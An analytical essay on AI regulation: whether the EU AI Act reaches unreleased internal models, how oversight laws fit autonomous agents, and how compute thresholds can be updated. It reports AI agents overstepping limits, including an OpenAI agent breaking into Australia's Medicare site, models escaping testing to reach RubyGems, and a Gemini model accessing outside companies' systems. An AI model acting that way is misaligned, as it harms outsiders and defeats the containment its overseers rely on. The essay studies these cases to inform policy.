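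In November, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that their companies could release these models safely. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

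An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility starts in training and includes its own use of models. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had already delayed pre-training of a recent model to improve security.

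The sources were anonymous, and an employee's fear is weaker evidence than a test result. But there is other evidence for the claim that matters most for the law, which is that the companies' best models are not the ones on sale. Anthropic itself documented Model 2, and one of its mathematicians used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

### The argument that the AI Act already covers these models

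Andrš argued in September 2026 that models a company never releases may still fall under the AI Act. Pistillo had set out the legal steps the previous December. Suppose a US company trains a general-purpose model, connects it to its code and tools, and lets its engineers in Paris use the result as a coding agent. It never offers the model to anyone else. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The model and its tools together form an AI system. The company has supplied this system for its own use in the EU, so it has put the system into service.
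2. Recital 97 also covers a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service. In that case the model "should be considered to be placed on the market".
3. The duties for general-purpose models therefore apply, including the heavier ones if the model poses systemic risk.
4. The exclusion for development and testing no longer helps the company, because it ends when the system goes into service.

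If all the engineers work in California, Pistillo relies on another provision, which extends the Act to companies outside the EU when people in the EU use their system's output. That output could include research results that the California office sends to colleagues in Paris.

The second step is the most important because, without it, the Act would cover the coding agent only as an AI system. Writing code is not one of the high-risk uses in Annex III, so the company would have few or no duties.

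The company might still claim the exclusion for scientific research. The Act doesn't define the term, but Recital 25 separates scientific research from "product-oriented" research. Pistillo compares this with a similar distinction in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research aims to develop products or improve production. By analogy, the exclusion would cover a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study it, but not one that helps the company use its chips more efficiently.

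He acknowledges that the analogy has weaknesses. Some science is done on an enormous scale, including the experiments at CERN's particle collider, and the EU's data protection law counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific. But even a broad definition of scientific research would not help a company whose model also writes code for its products, because the Act excludes only models whose sole purpose is research.

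### The reading that leaves them out

The opposing case begins with the sentence that defines the Act's scope. It covers providers "placing on the market or putting into service" AI systems, but only providers placing general-purpose models on the market. Legislators used "putting into service" for systems in the same sentence, so they probably left it out for models on purpose. The research exclusion in the definition of a general-purpose model supports the same reading.

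Recital 97 is a weak basis for overcoming this. EU courts use recitals to clarify an article but not to override it, and Pistillo himself uses this principle to reject a wider research exemption in another recital. Recital 97 also states that the model duties should "in any case" not apply to purely internal processes, which suggests that the exemption takes priority over the sentence about models built into a provider's own system.

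There are two good replies to the narrow reading. The European Commission's guidelines list use "for internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market, so the Commission does not think a model has to leave the company to count. And if the narrow reading left out in-house systems built on general-purpose models, the Act would, strangely, cover in-house systems built on narrow models but not those built on more capable ones.

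The dispute may depend on what "essential" means. If a company uses an unreleased model to produce training data for a chatbot that it sells, the model is arguably essential to that product. Anthropic's uses of Model 2 seem close to this. A model that only helps staff explore mathematics would more easily count as purely internal. The argument that the law covers models in real use inside a company is therefore plausible, but it depends on an inference that only the Court of Justice can confirm.

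It is much weaker for a model still in testing, as OpenAI's models were when they reached Hugging Face. The exception for real-world testing was probably written for deliberate trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI did not intend its models to leave the test environment. Zhang concludes that the internal research model fell outside the Act's definitions, though she sees real room for other interpretations. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act did require OpenAI to report this incident, but that companies may not have to report future ones. OpenAI told both the EU's AI Office and the public about the incident.

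The duties are clearer for a model that eventually goes on sale. Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) notes that they then cover the model's whole lifecycle, starting with the large pre-training run. But a company that never intends to place a model on the market can argue that these duties never began.

Despite this uncertainty, the Commission used its new powers for the first time in late August 2026 to demand information from leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026). By October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). As of early December, it did not appear to have decided whether the Act covers the models involved.

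### Rules written with internal use in mind

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models deals with models kept inside the company better than the Act does. Companies that sign it agree to assess systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle and to continue developing or using the model only if they find those risks acceptable. The code defines "use" to include the company's own use. It also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, and signatories must tell the AI Office how they have used a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. But the code is a voluntary way to comply with the Act, so it can't cover a model that the Act leaves out.

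California's SB 53 explicitly covers internal use in its operative text. A large frontier developer must describe in its safety framework how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. It must also send the state summaries of these assessments, normally every three months.

The duty is fairly light, though. The developer chooses its own methods, and the state does not test the model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that might break into another company's servers and cause modest damage could fall well below that threshold. Zhang also points out that the main disclosure duties in California and Illinois still begin when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model.

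Illinois's law goes further. It names development as well as deployment and requires annual third-party audits. An auditor can examine how a company handles models that outsiders never see, although a yearly audit may miss a model that staff used for only a few months. New York's amended RAISE Act closely follows California's law, so it will probably treat internal use similarly.

Under the proposed SAFE AI Act, the government evaluators inside AI companies could test a model before the company's staff begin to rely on it. This is the most direct answer to the problem Axios described, but it would have come too late to protect Hugging Face unless the evaluators also supervised the tests. Testing a dangerous model safely requires isolating it from outside networks, so the duty to isolate it has to begin before the first test.

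Applying every duty from a model's first test would be excessive. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates many exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release. Fully documenting each one would take a lot of work, and a regulator would learn little from it. A drafter could instead require containment from the first test and documentation only once staff use the model for real work.

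### The incentive to keep a model in-house

A law that applies only at release can make the public less safe by giving companies a reason not to release their models. Suppose a developer can't show that its new model is safe. Releasing the model would require the developer to evaluate it, document it and report incidents. The developer can avoid these duties by keeping the model inside the company, and can still use it to write software and train the next model. Outside researchers then have no chance to find the model's faults.

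No developer is known to have kept a model in-house to avoid a law. Holding a model back means losing sales, which gives developers a strong reason to release. A company may also hold a model back for good safety reasons. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. The delay kept the model away from malicious users, but it also lengthened the time that only OpenAI had it. A developer loses less by keeping a model in-house when the model can contribute more to its own research.

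A company could also sell a model's work without selling access to the model. Mills reports that some people see this as a solution in which the strongest models stay inside the leading companies and outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. A disclosure duty triggered by deploying the model itself might never apply. The EU's exemption for internal processes probably would not protect the company, because the model would be essential to a product it sells.

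## Rules that assume a person checks what the AI does

Many laws rely on a person to catch an AI system's mistakes once a company is using it. They assume that the system produces a score, a recommendation or a piece of text, and that someone reads this output and decides what to do. That describes a CV-ranking tool fairly well, but it is a poor description of an *agent*, an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions toward a goal, with little or no human approval of each step.

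### Where three laws put the person

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (consolidated text, European Commission's *Article 14* page). Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. The provider must also help them stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the *deployer*, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

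Article 14 doesn't require anyone to check every output. It comes close only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities from this rule. For other high-risk systems, oversight must be in proportion to the risks, the context and the system's autonomy. Article 14 and the other high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

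In New York City's 2021 law on hiring tools, the person's role instead helps determine whether the law applies. The law covers tools that issue a "simplified output", such as a score, and that employers use to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 30% of men and 21% of women, for example, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.7.

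The law took effect on 1 January 2023, but Reed Smith (2023) notes that the city delayed enforcement until July, after publishing a final rule. The rule defines "substantially assist or replace" narrowly. The law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If an employer gives the tool's score 40% of the weight and an interview and a written test 30% each, the law applies. If the employer changes the weights to 33%, 34% and 33% respectively, the law no longer applies, though the score affects applicants almost as much as before.

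Colorado's 2024 AI Act had a broader test, covering systems that made, or were a "substantial factor" in making, a consequential decision about matters such as jobs, housing or credit. A factor was substantial if it was generated by an AI system, assisted the decision and could alter the outcome. According to Proskauer's *What Colorado AI law's major rewrite means for employers*, employers would have needed risk management programmes and impact assessments. The law provided for human involvement mainly after the decision. Someone who lost out could appeal and, where technically feasible, have a person review the case.

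The Colorado Act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 despite "reservations" (EPIC, *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, 2026). Its start date moved from February 2026 to 30 June 2026, and it drew heavy industry criticism and a federal lawsuit (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI landscape*). On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a narrower replacement, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

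Industry opposition is weak evidence that Colorado had misjudged what AI can do, and the replacement law makes much the same assumptions about how people use AI. It applies when automated tools "materially influence" a consequential decision. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado rewrites its AI law before it takes effect* (2026) describes these tools as processing personal data and generating outputs such as predictions and recommendations. The law also keeps a role for human review, along with notices and record-keeping, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*.

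### Reviewers who defer and employers who opt out

It was well known long before AI agents that human reviewers have an incentive to agree with the machine, because disagreeing usually means giving a reason before moving on to the next case. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* says that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea, and that reviewers often can't tell how a model reached its result.

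Even a careful reviewer may miss a tool's mistakes by checking only the cases it selected. Suppose 400 people apply for a job, a tool shortlists 20, and a recruiter reads those 20 applications closely. If the tool wrongly rejected one in twenty of the other 380, the recruiter has seen none of those 19 good applicants. To have a 95% chance of finding even one, the recruiter would need to read about 55 of the rejected applications, which would use up much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

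Better models may make this worse. A recruiter who finds a mistake in every tenth recommendation has a reason to stay alert, but one who finds a mistake in every thousandth will probably stop checking.

Article 14 deals with automation bias mainly by requiring providers to make people aware of it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for it between providers and deployers. The division matters because the provider can put a warning on the screen, but the employer deploying the system decides how long a recruiter has to review each application.

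Another problem with New York's law is that employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found published bias audits from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

The other 95% weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have concluded that their recruiters' judgment counted for more than the score. An outsider can't tell these employers apart from those that ignored the law, which is why the researchers called the result "null compliance". If a rule stops applying when a person has enough influence over a decision, employers have a reason to claim that someone has that influence.

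The European Commission tried to rule out this argument in its May 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk systems. Under the draft, human involvement has "no effect" on whether a system's purpose is on the high-risk list. It can only help a provider show that the system does a narrow procedural or preparatory task, and a provider can't avoid the rules just by requiring human review. For example, the Commission treats a tool that ranks job candidates as high-risk even though recruiters are free to override it, because its rankings are a primary input to the decision.

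### An agent told to fill a vacancy

The laws' assumptions are easiest to compare when applied to the same task. Suppose an employer gives an agent access to its email, calendar and applicant database and tells it to fill a vacancy for a bookkeeper. The agent decides on the requirements, writes the advertisement and searches professional networks for suitable candidates. It then ranks 400 applications, sends 380 rejections, asks the remaining 20 applicants for more information and books interviews with six, where the manager makes their first real decision.

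Here is how each law would treat the task if it were in force:

| | EU AI Act, with the draft guidelines | New York City law | Colorado's 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing requirements | High-risk, because the agent also judges applicants against them | Outside the law | Inside the law if it could alter who gets the job |
| Searching for people | High-risk | Outside the law, because nobody has applied yet | Possibly inside the law |
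| Ranking and rejecting | High-risk | Inside the law if the agent's output counts most | Inside the law |
| Booking interviews | Procedural by itself, but part of a high-risk system here | Outside the law | Probably outside the law by itself |
| Where the law expects a person | Overseeing the agent throughout, able to override or stop it | Nowhere, but a person with enough influence takes the tool outside the law | Reviewing an appeal after a rejection |
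| Who has duties | The agent's provider, and the employer as deployer | The employer, or an employment agency | The agent's developer, and the employer as deployer |

The EU column depends on a part of the draft guidelines that treats an agent's linked actions as a single system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. A provider therefore can't split the work into small, harmless-looking steps and claim an exemption for each. This is a sensible way to deal with agents, and the New York law has no similar provision.

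New York's test might not even apply to the ranking step. If the agent reads each application, writes a few notes and sends some invitations, it is debatable whether it has issued a "simplified output", though sorting people into invited and rejected looks a lot like a classification. The yearly audit is also less informative for an agent. A conventional tool scores every applicant for a job by the same method, while an agent may work out new criteria for each vacancy, so a good result on last year's vacancies is weak evidence about the next one.

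In the EU, responsibility is fairly clear if a company sells the agent for recruitment, because that company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. If the employer uses a general-purpose agent instead, responsibility depends on how the developer markets the agent, as with a chatbot.

AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* advises teams to review an agent's classification whenever they change its purpose, tools, data access or affected users. Its example is a document summariser that someone connects to hiring records and asks to rank applicants. This is good advice for people who reconfigure an agent, but an agent that chooses its own tools can make the same kind of change mid-task.

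For example, the bookkeeping agent might find an online personality test, send it to the 20 remaining applicants and use the scores to choose six. A second AI system would then be evaluating people for a job. The employer is arguably its deployer, because the agent used it on the employer's behalf, but the employer can't assign trained staff to oversee a system it has never heard of. The AI Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have written agreements with most suppliers of the tools the system uses. This assumes the provider knows who those suppliers are before anyone uses the system.

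A person may press the stop button too late. An AI agent can send 380 job rejections in a few minutes, and the applicants will have read them before anyone looks. The employer can still write again to apologise, but it can't undo the sharing of the applicants' data with the personality-test company.

Providers can fix some of this by making the agent wait for approval before it does anything that is hard to undo. Article 14 arguably already requires this, since oversight must match the system's autonomy. But if the agent asks the manager to approve 380 rejections at once, the manager is likely to click "yes", which brings back the older problem of deference. If it asks about each one separately, the employer gains much less from using an agent. Approval works best when the agent rarely needs it and the person can understand what is at stake, such as when the agent is about to send applicants'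 data to a new company.

### The Medicare breach in Australia

In the recruitment example, a mistake by the agent mostly affects the applicants. An agent with access to the internet can also affect organisations unrelated to its task.

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, then broke into the Medicare website and retrieved both public and non-public data.

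OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The agency's staff noticed the email about a day and a half later, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, told OpenAI's chief executive that he was disappointed by the slow disclosure, according to Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*.

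The known damage was limited. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information, or had deleted data, though Hollingworth reported that the incident might have affected three other government systems. The breach is therefore weak evidence of how much harm agents do, but much better evidence that they can affect outsiders, since Services Australia was not using the agent and the agent was not making a decision about anyone.

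None of the three laws would have helped, even if they had all applied in Australia. The New York and Colorado laws protect people who are the subject of a decision. Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, and the EU's list of these does not include research on medical spending. There has also been at least one other breach. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that in September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a security test.

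A person could not have caught this by reading along, because OpenAI's review covered too many runs. Reading a billion runs at one per second would take more than 30 years. At that scale, software has to do most of the checking, and people can look only at what it flags. Nobody could comply with a law that required a person to read every run.

### Whether existing EU rules already cover agents

The European Commission doesn't think the AI Act needs a separate category for agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, it reasons that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and, with an interface, also forms an AI system, so the rules for both apply. These include the ban on harmful manipulation, the transparency rules that began in August 2026 and, for an agent with a high-risk purpose, Article 14 once it takes effect. But the Commission calls its views preliminary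 and says it may develop further strategies if needed. It has also invited bids for technical work on evaluating agents' safety and security.

In November 2025, Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that the Act's definition of an AI system might not capture agents' autonomous actions (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). The definition covers systems whose outputs can affect their surroundings, whether physical or virtual. Its examples of outputs are predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, and it doesn't mention actions. But these are only examples, and an agent that chooses to send an email has made a decision that affects its surroundings, so the Commission is probably right that the definition covers agents. It's harder to say whether duties that lawmakers wrote with outputs in mind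 do much good when the system acts.

Other EU laws help in some cases. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists overlapping duties under data protection, cybersecurity, product liability and several other laws. The most useful for the rejected bookkeepers is the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts solely automated decisions with significant effects. Where it allows such decisions, it usually gives people a right to human intervention. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. This makes it harder for companies to avoid the rule by adding a reviewer who merely passes on the machine's output. The rule applies even more clearly to an agent that rejects 380 people before anyone has looked.

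The view that existing duties are enough is therefore fairly convincing for job applicants but weaker for outsiders such as Services Australia. A Commission spokesperson said in September that the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Soares reports that Brussels believes OpenAI missed a report the Act required about a May incident, in which its models escaped testing and interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing software. But an incident report comes after the harm. In the US, developers may not have to report such incidents at all. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed there so far wouldn't cover them.

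Compensation is uncertain too. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that under the EU's Product Liability Directive a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. He asked whether a developer should be able to defend itself by saying it didn't want the incident, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent it. The directive also compensates only individuals, so a government agency couldn't claim under it. In the US, the liability rule in the proposed SAFE AI Act is meant for this kind of harm.

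Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, wants regulators to specify which safeguards they can demand after an incident, possibly including limits on a model's internet access until its developer fixes the problem. Unlike a stop button, such limits would work even when nobody was watching the agent.

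## Ways to let a legal threshold change

Legal scholars described most of these failures long before there were laws about language models. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), Lyria Bennett Moses argued that new technology creates four kinds of legal problems: new conduct may need a new rule, it may be unclear how an existing rule applies, a rule may cover too much or too little, or a rule may lose its purpose because the facts behind it have changed. An outdated compute threshold mostly has the third problem.

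Legislators can write rules that don't depend on any particular technology. In *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (2006), Bert-Jaap Koops called neutrality a good starting point but warned that a rule abstract enough to last may be too vague to follow. Article 51 of the EU AI Act combines an abstract test with a specific number. The test, "high-impact capabilities", can't go out of date but is hard to apply before a model is trained. The figure of 10^25 operations is easy to apply, but it soon became outdated.

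Legislators who don't know how a technology will develop can also pass a law that expires on a set date unless they renew it. Sofia Ranchordás defended this approach in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014). She argued that the deadline makes legislators evaluate the law, and that an expiry date need not harm legal certainty if everyone knows the date and the terms of the evaluation in advance.

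AI laws have mostly set a precise number and let someone change it later. They differ in who can change it, whether it can be raised, lowered or both, and what happens if nobody acts.

### Letting officials set the number

The EU lets the Commission change the 10^25 threshold by delegated act. The Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the change and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council. The change takes effect unless either objects within three months, or six if they extend the period. The Commission has this power for five years from August 2024. The power renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes renewal, and either can revoke it earlier.

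This is fast enough because, at the average growth rate Epoch AI reports of 4.4-fold a year, the largest training run grows by about half in three months. The Commission can also raise or lower the threshold, so it can correct both over-inclusion and under-inclusion.

The European Commission has a similar but narrower power over the list of high-risk uses in Annex III. It can add uses only within the eight areas that legislators chose. For example, it could add a new kind of workplace monitoring, but not a ninth area for agents that do scientific research.

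Parliament and the Council keep reasonable control, since each can stop a change by itself. Companies have less legal certainty, because they may start a training run under one threshold and finish it under another. Lobbying is also likely to be lopsided. If the Commission considers raising the threshold to 10^26, every company with a model between the current threshold and the new one knows exactly what it would gain. The people a lower threshold might protect are less likely to lobby, because they don't know who they are.

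South Korea's AI Basic Act gives the executive even more freedom. The National Assembly passed it in December 2024 without setting a compute threshold, leaving that to presidential decree. Developers of AI systems whose total training compute exceeds the threshold must identify and reduce risks and monitor for safety incidents. The government published a draft decree in November 2025, and the final version took effect with the Act on 22 January 2026. The decree set the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the American laws.

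The government can amend the decree without a vote in the Assembly, normally after about 40 days of public comment. It could therefore raise or lower a badly chosen threshold within a few months. But the Assembly created a duty without deciding who it would apply to. A government that disliked the duty could, without changing the Act, set the threshold so high that no developer had to comply. Companies also have to lobby only the government.

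Changing a threshold can't fix a duty that falls on the wrong actor, starts at the wrong moment or is impossible to perform, however much freedom officials have to change it. Lowering the threshold is also a clumsy way to catch unusually efficient models. To cover DeepSeek's R1, which took roughly 4 × 10^24 operations to train, the EU would have had to cut its threshold by more than half, and would then also have covered less capable models that used the same amount of compute.

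Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, points to the EU's voluntary code of practice, which can deal with some of these other failures. The Act leaves many details of the duties for general-purpose models to this code, which nearly a thousand stakeholders helped draft. Uuk, who works at the Future of Life Institute and helped shape these parts of the Act, calls the code a way to update expectations without reopening the law. For instance, the drafters could replace a type of safety test that no longer provides useful information. But companies can decline to sign the code, as Meta did.

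### Keeping the decision with the legislature

California's SB 53 has a weaker mechanism. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review how the law defines a frontier model and the companies that develop one, including the large ones. It can recommend changes to these definitions, but only the legislature can make them.

Senator Scott Wiener, the sponsor of SB 53, had earlier proposed a much stronger updating power in SB 1047. That bill would have required a state agency to issue regulations every year updating the definition of a covered model, subject to approval by a new Board of Frontier Models, according to the legislative tracker LegiPlex. In SB 53, lawmakers made a concession to opponents by dropping the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a developer. The opponents included two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership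 Group and the Chamber of Progress, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Three other business associations opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it. Critics can thus try to remove an updating power from a bill before any official uses it.

The department's instructions also limit what it is likely to recommend. The statute, as reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, tells it to consider whether a developer can find out before training if the law covers it, whether that is simple to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Training compute does well on all three. The department must also align its definition with any federal one, as far as the state law's purposes allow. If Congress adopted 10^26, California would have a reason to keep the same figure even if the evidence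 favored a different one.

A more serious problem is that the review has to keep the definition of a frontier model focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". As the largest models grow, that requirement suggests raising the threshold. Yet the findings in AGORA's version of the law, *California SB 53* (2025), say that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. The department can mention this in its report, but the legislature didn't ask it to change the definition to cover such models.

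In theory, a recommendation can correct any of the five kinds of failure, because the legislature can rewrite any part of the law. But the process is slow. If the department recommends a new number on 1 January 2027, a bill introduced that winter could pass by September and would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. At the average rate, the largest training run would grow about 4.4-fold in that year. The advantages are that elected legislators keep full control and companies get plenty of warning.

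The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, also keeps the decision with the legislature. As Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes it, the bill would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to put them through a Department of Energy testing programme before release, and would fine those that refused at least $1 million a day. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of the systems covered, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

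A joint resolution, like an ordinary bill, has to pass both chambers and go to the president. Unless Congress gave these resolutions a faster procedure, approval would take as long as passing a new law, and the Secretary could do little more than suggest changes. Congress may still have good reason to require its approval, because a company above the threshold couldn't release its model without government testing. Moving the threshold would therefore change which companies need the government's cooperation to sell a product.

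Under the bill, a new threshold proposed by the Secretary would take effect only if Congress approved it, whereas in the EU a delegated act takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. American drafters can't simply copy the EU, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one chamber of Congress can't cancel an executive decision by itself. If Congress wants firm control over each change, it therefore has to require its own approval, which delays the change.

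### A number that can only go up

Under the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill from July 2026, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, "may by regulation increase" the 10^26 threshold and the revenue and spending amounts that define larger developers. The bill grants no power to decrease them, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office also mentions only increases.

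The rest of the provision doesn't fit this limit well. The Under Secretary must set each threshold at the level that best covers the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leaves out the others. The bill lists several factors to consider, including advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the number. If the Under Secretary found in 2028 that models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could help someone build a biological weapon, they would need to lower the threshold to meet these criteria but would have no power to do so.

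The bill may let the Under Secretary lower the threshold after raising it, though never below 10^26. It allows the Under Secretary to increase the number "specified" in the definition, which is 10^26. An Under Secretary who had raised the threshold to 10^27 could argue that a later regulation setting it at 3 × 10^26 was still an increase over the specified number. A company caught by the change would probably challenge it in court.

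Letting officials raise the threshold but not lower it gives smaller developers unusually good legal certainty, because a company that stays below 10^26 knows that no official can bring it under the law. Companies also get at least 180 days between the publication of a change and the date it takes effect. But the rule invites one-sided lobbying, since companies can gain by asking for a higher threshold, while safety groups can only ask that it stay the same.

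The bill is much more flexible about what covered companies must do. The Under Secretary has to review the minimum requirements for their safety frameworks at least once a year and can make them stricter. The Under Secretary must also revoke an outside evaluator's licence if technological change makes its methods obsolete. So the drafters expected tests to become outdated, but they gave officials no means to respond if models below the threshold became capable enough to warrant coverage. It is unclear whether Trahan's November revision keeps this rule. Obernolte, who led the July version with her, is not formally on the new bill, according to Hashim and colleagues.

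### Tying the number to other models

A law can also tie its threshold to a quantity that changes, as tax brackets are tied to inflation. For AI, the natural reference is the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning forecast that a threshold at a tenth the size of that run would cover a fairly steady number of new models each year.

An index of this kind corrects over-inclusion automatically. It cannot correct under-inclusion, because larger training runs can only raise the threshold. It also makes a company's duties depend on its rivals' training runs. Suppose the largest run is 6 × 10^27 operations and a company plans one of 8 × 10^26. The threshold is 6 × 10^26, so the law covers the company. If a competitor finishes a run of 1.5 × 10^28 six months later, the threshold rises to 1.5 × 10^27 and the law no longer covers the company, though its model is no less dangerous. A regulator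 could reduce the uncertainty by publishing the figure once a year, but it would need to know how large everyone's training runs are.

The closest thing to an index that a government has adopted used a different reference, the best open-weight model. In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule mainly about exporting AI chips. It also introduced controls on exporting the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one.

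The reasoning suits export control, because stopping a company from exporting a model protects nothing if anyone in the world can download a stronger one. As open-weight models improved, the rule would have lifted controls on closed models that no longer gave a foreign government anything new.

It would suit a safety law less well. A safety law tries to make developers test their models and report incidents, and those duties don't become pointless when someone else publishes a stronger model. A company could also free its older closed models from those duties by publishing the weights of a newer one. Finally, the law would need a way to measure which models are "less powerful". Comparing training compute would be simple if the open model's developer disclosed its figure, but it would underrate efficient models like DeepSeek's. Comparing capabilities would bring back the difficulty that compute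 thresholds were meant to avoid.

Nobody found out how the index would work in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The department said the rule burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. These objections concerned the chip controls far more than the threshold for weights, so the withdrawal is not evidence against indexing. However, an index can keep a threshold current only while the rule containing it remains in force.

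### Laws that expire

An expiry date lets legislators correct any failed premise, in principle, because it makes them review the whole law. They can move a duty from one company to another or drop a test that nobody can carry out.

It is hard to choose an expiry date that suits both the threshold and the rest of the law. The programme in the Hawley and Blumenthal bill would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. If the compute needed for a given level of capability fell threefold a year, the low end of the estimates, it would fall by a factor of about 2,000 over that time. Seven years may be a sensible interval for reviewing whether the Energy Department should test AI models, but it is too long to keep a threshold current. A one-year expiry date would keep the threshold more current but make the rest of the law work less well, because neither companies nor the regulator could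 plan.

Expiry also depends on the legislature being able to act when the date comes. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about cyberattacks, had wide support but still lapsed at the end of September 2025, as a budget dispute shut down much of the federal government. Congress revived it about six weeks later. The federal AI draft of June 2026 would have extended it through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). This process fell well short of the careful evaluation Ranchordás had in mind, because the lapse did not test whether the law worked and the proposed extension was part of a bill on another subject.

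The effect of an expiry date also depends on who would lose when the provision lapses. A company that dislikes a safety law can oppose renewal or hope that Congress doesn't get to it. The June draft instead set an expiry date for its limits on state laws about AI development, which would last three years, according to a Future of Privacy Forum analysis. Companies could face separate state rules again when the limits ended, so they would have had a strong reason to return to Congress, and safety groups could have asked for something in exchange.

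Short expiry dates work better for narrow decisions. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary could renew the final order only with a new finding. Each order involves one model and one official, so reviewing the evidence every three months is realistic. If the developer had fixed the problem, the order would lapse or the Secretary would have to lift it.

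### What happens when nobody acts

The techniques look more alike if one asks what each does when officials and legislators are busy with something else:

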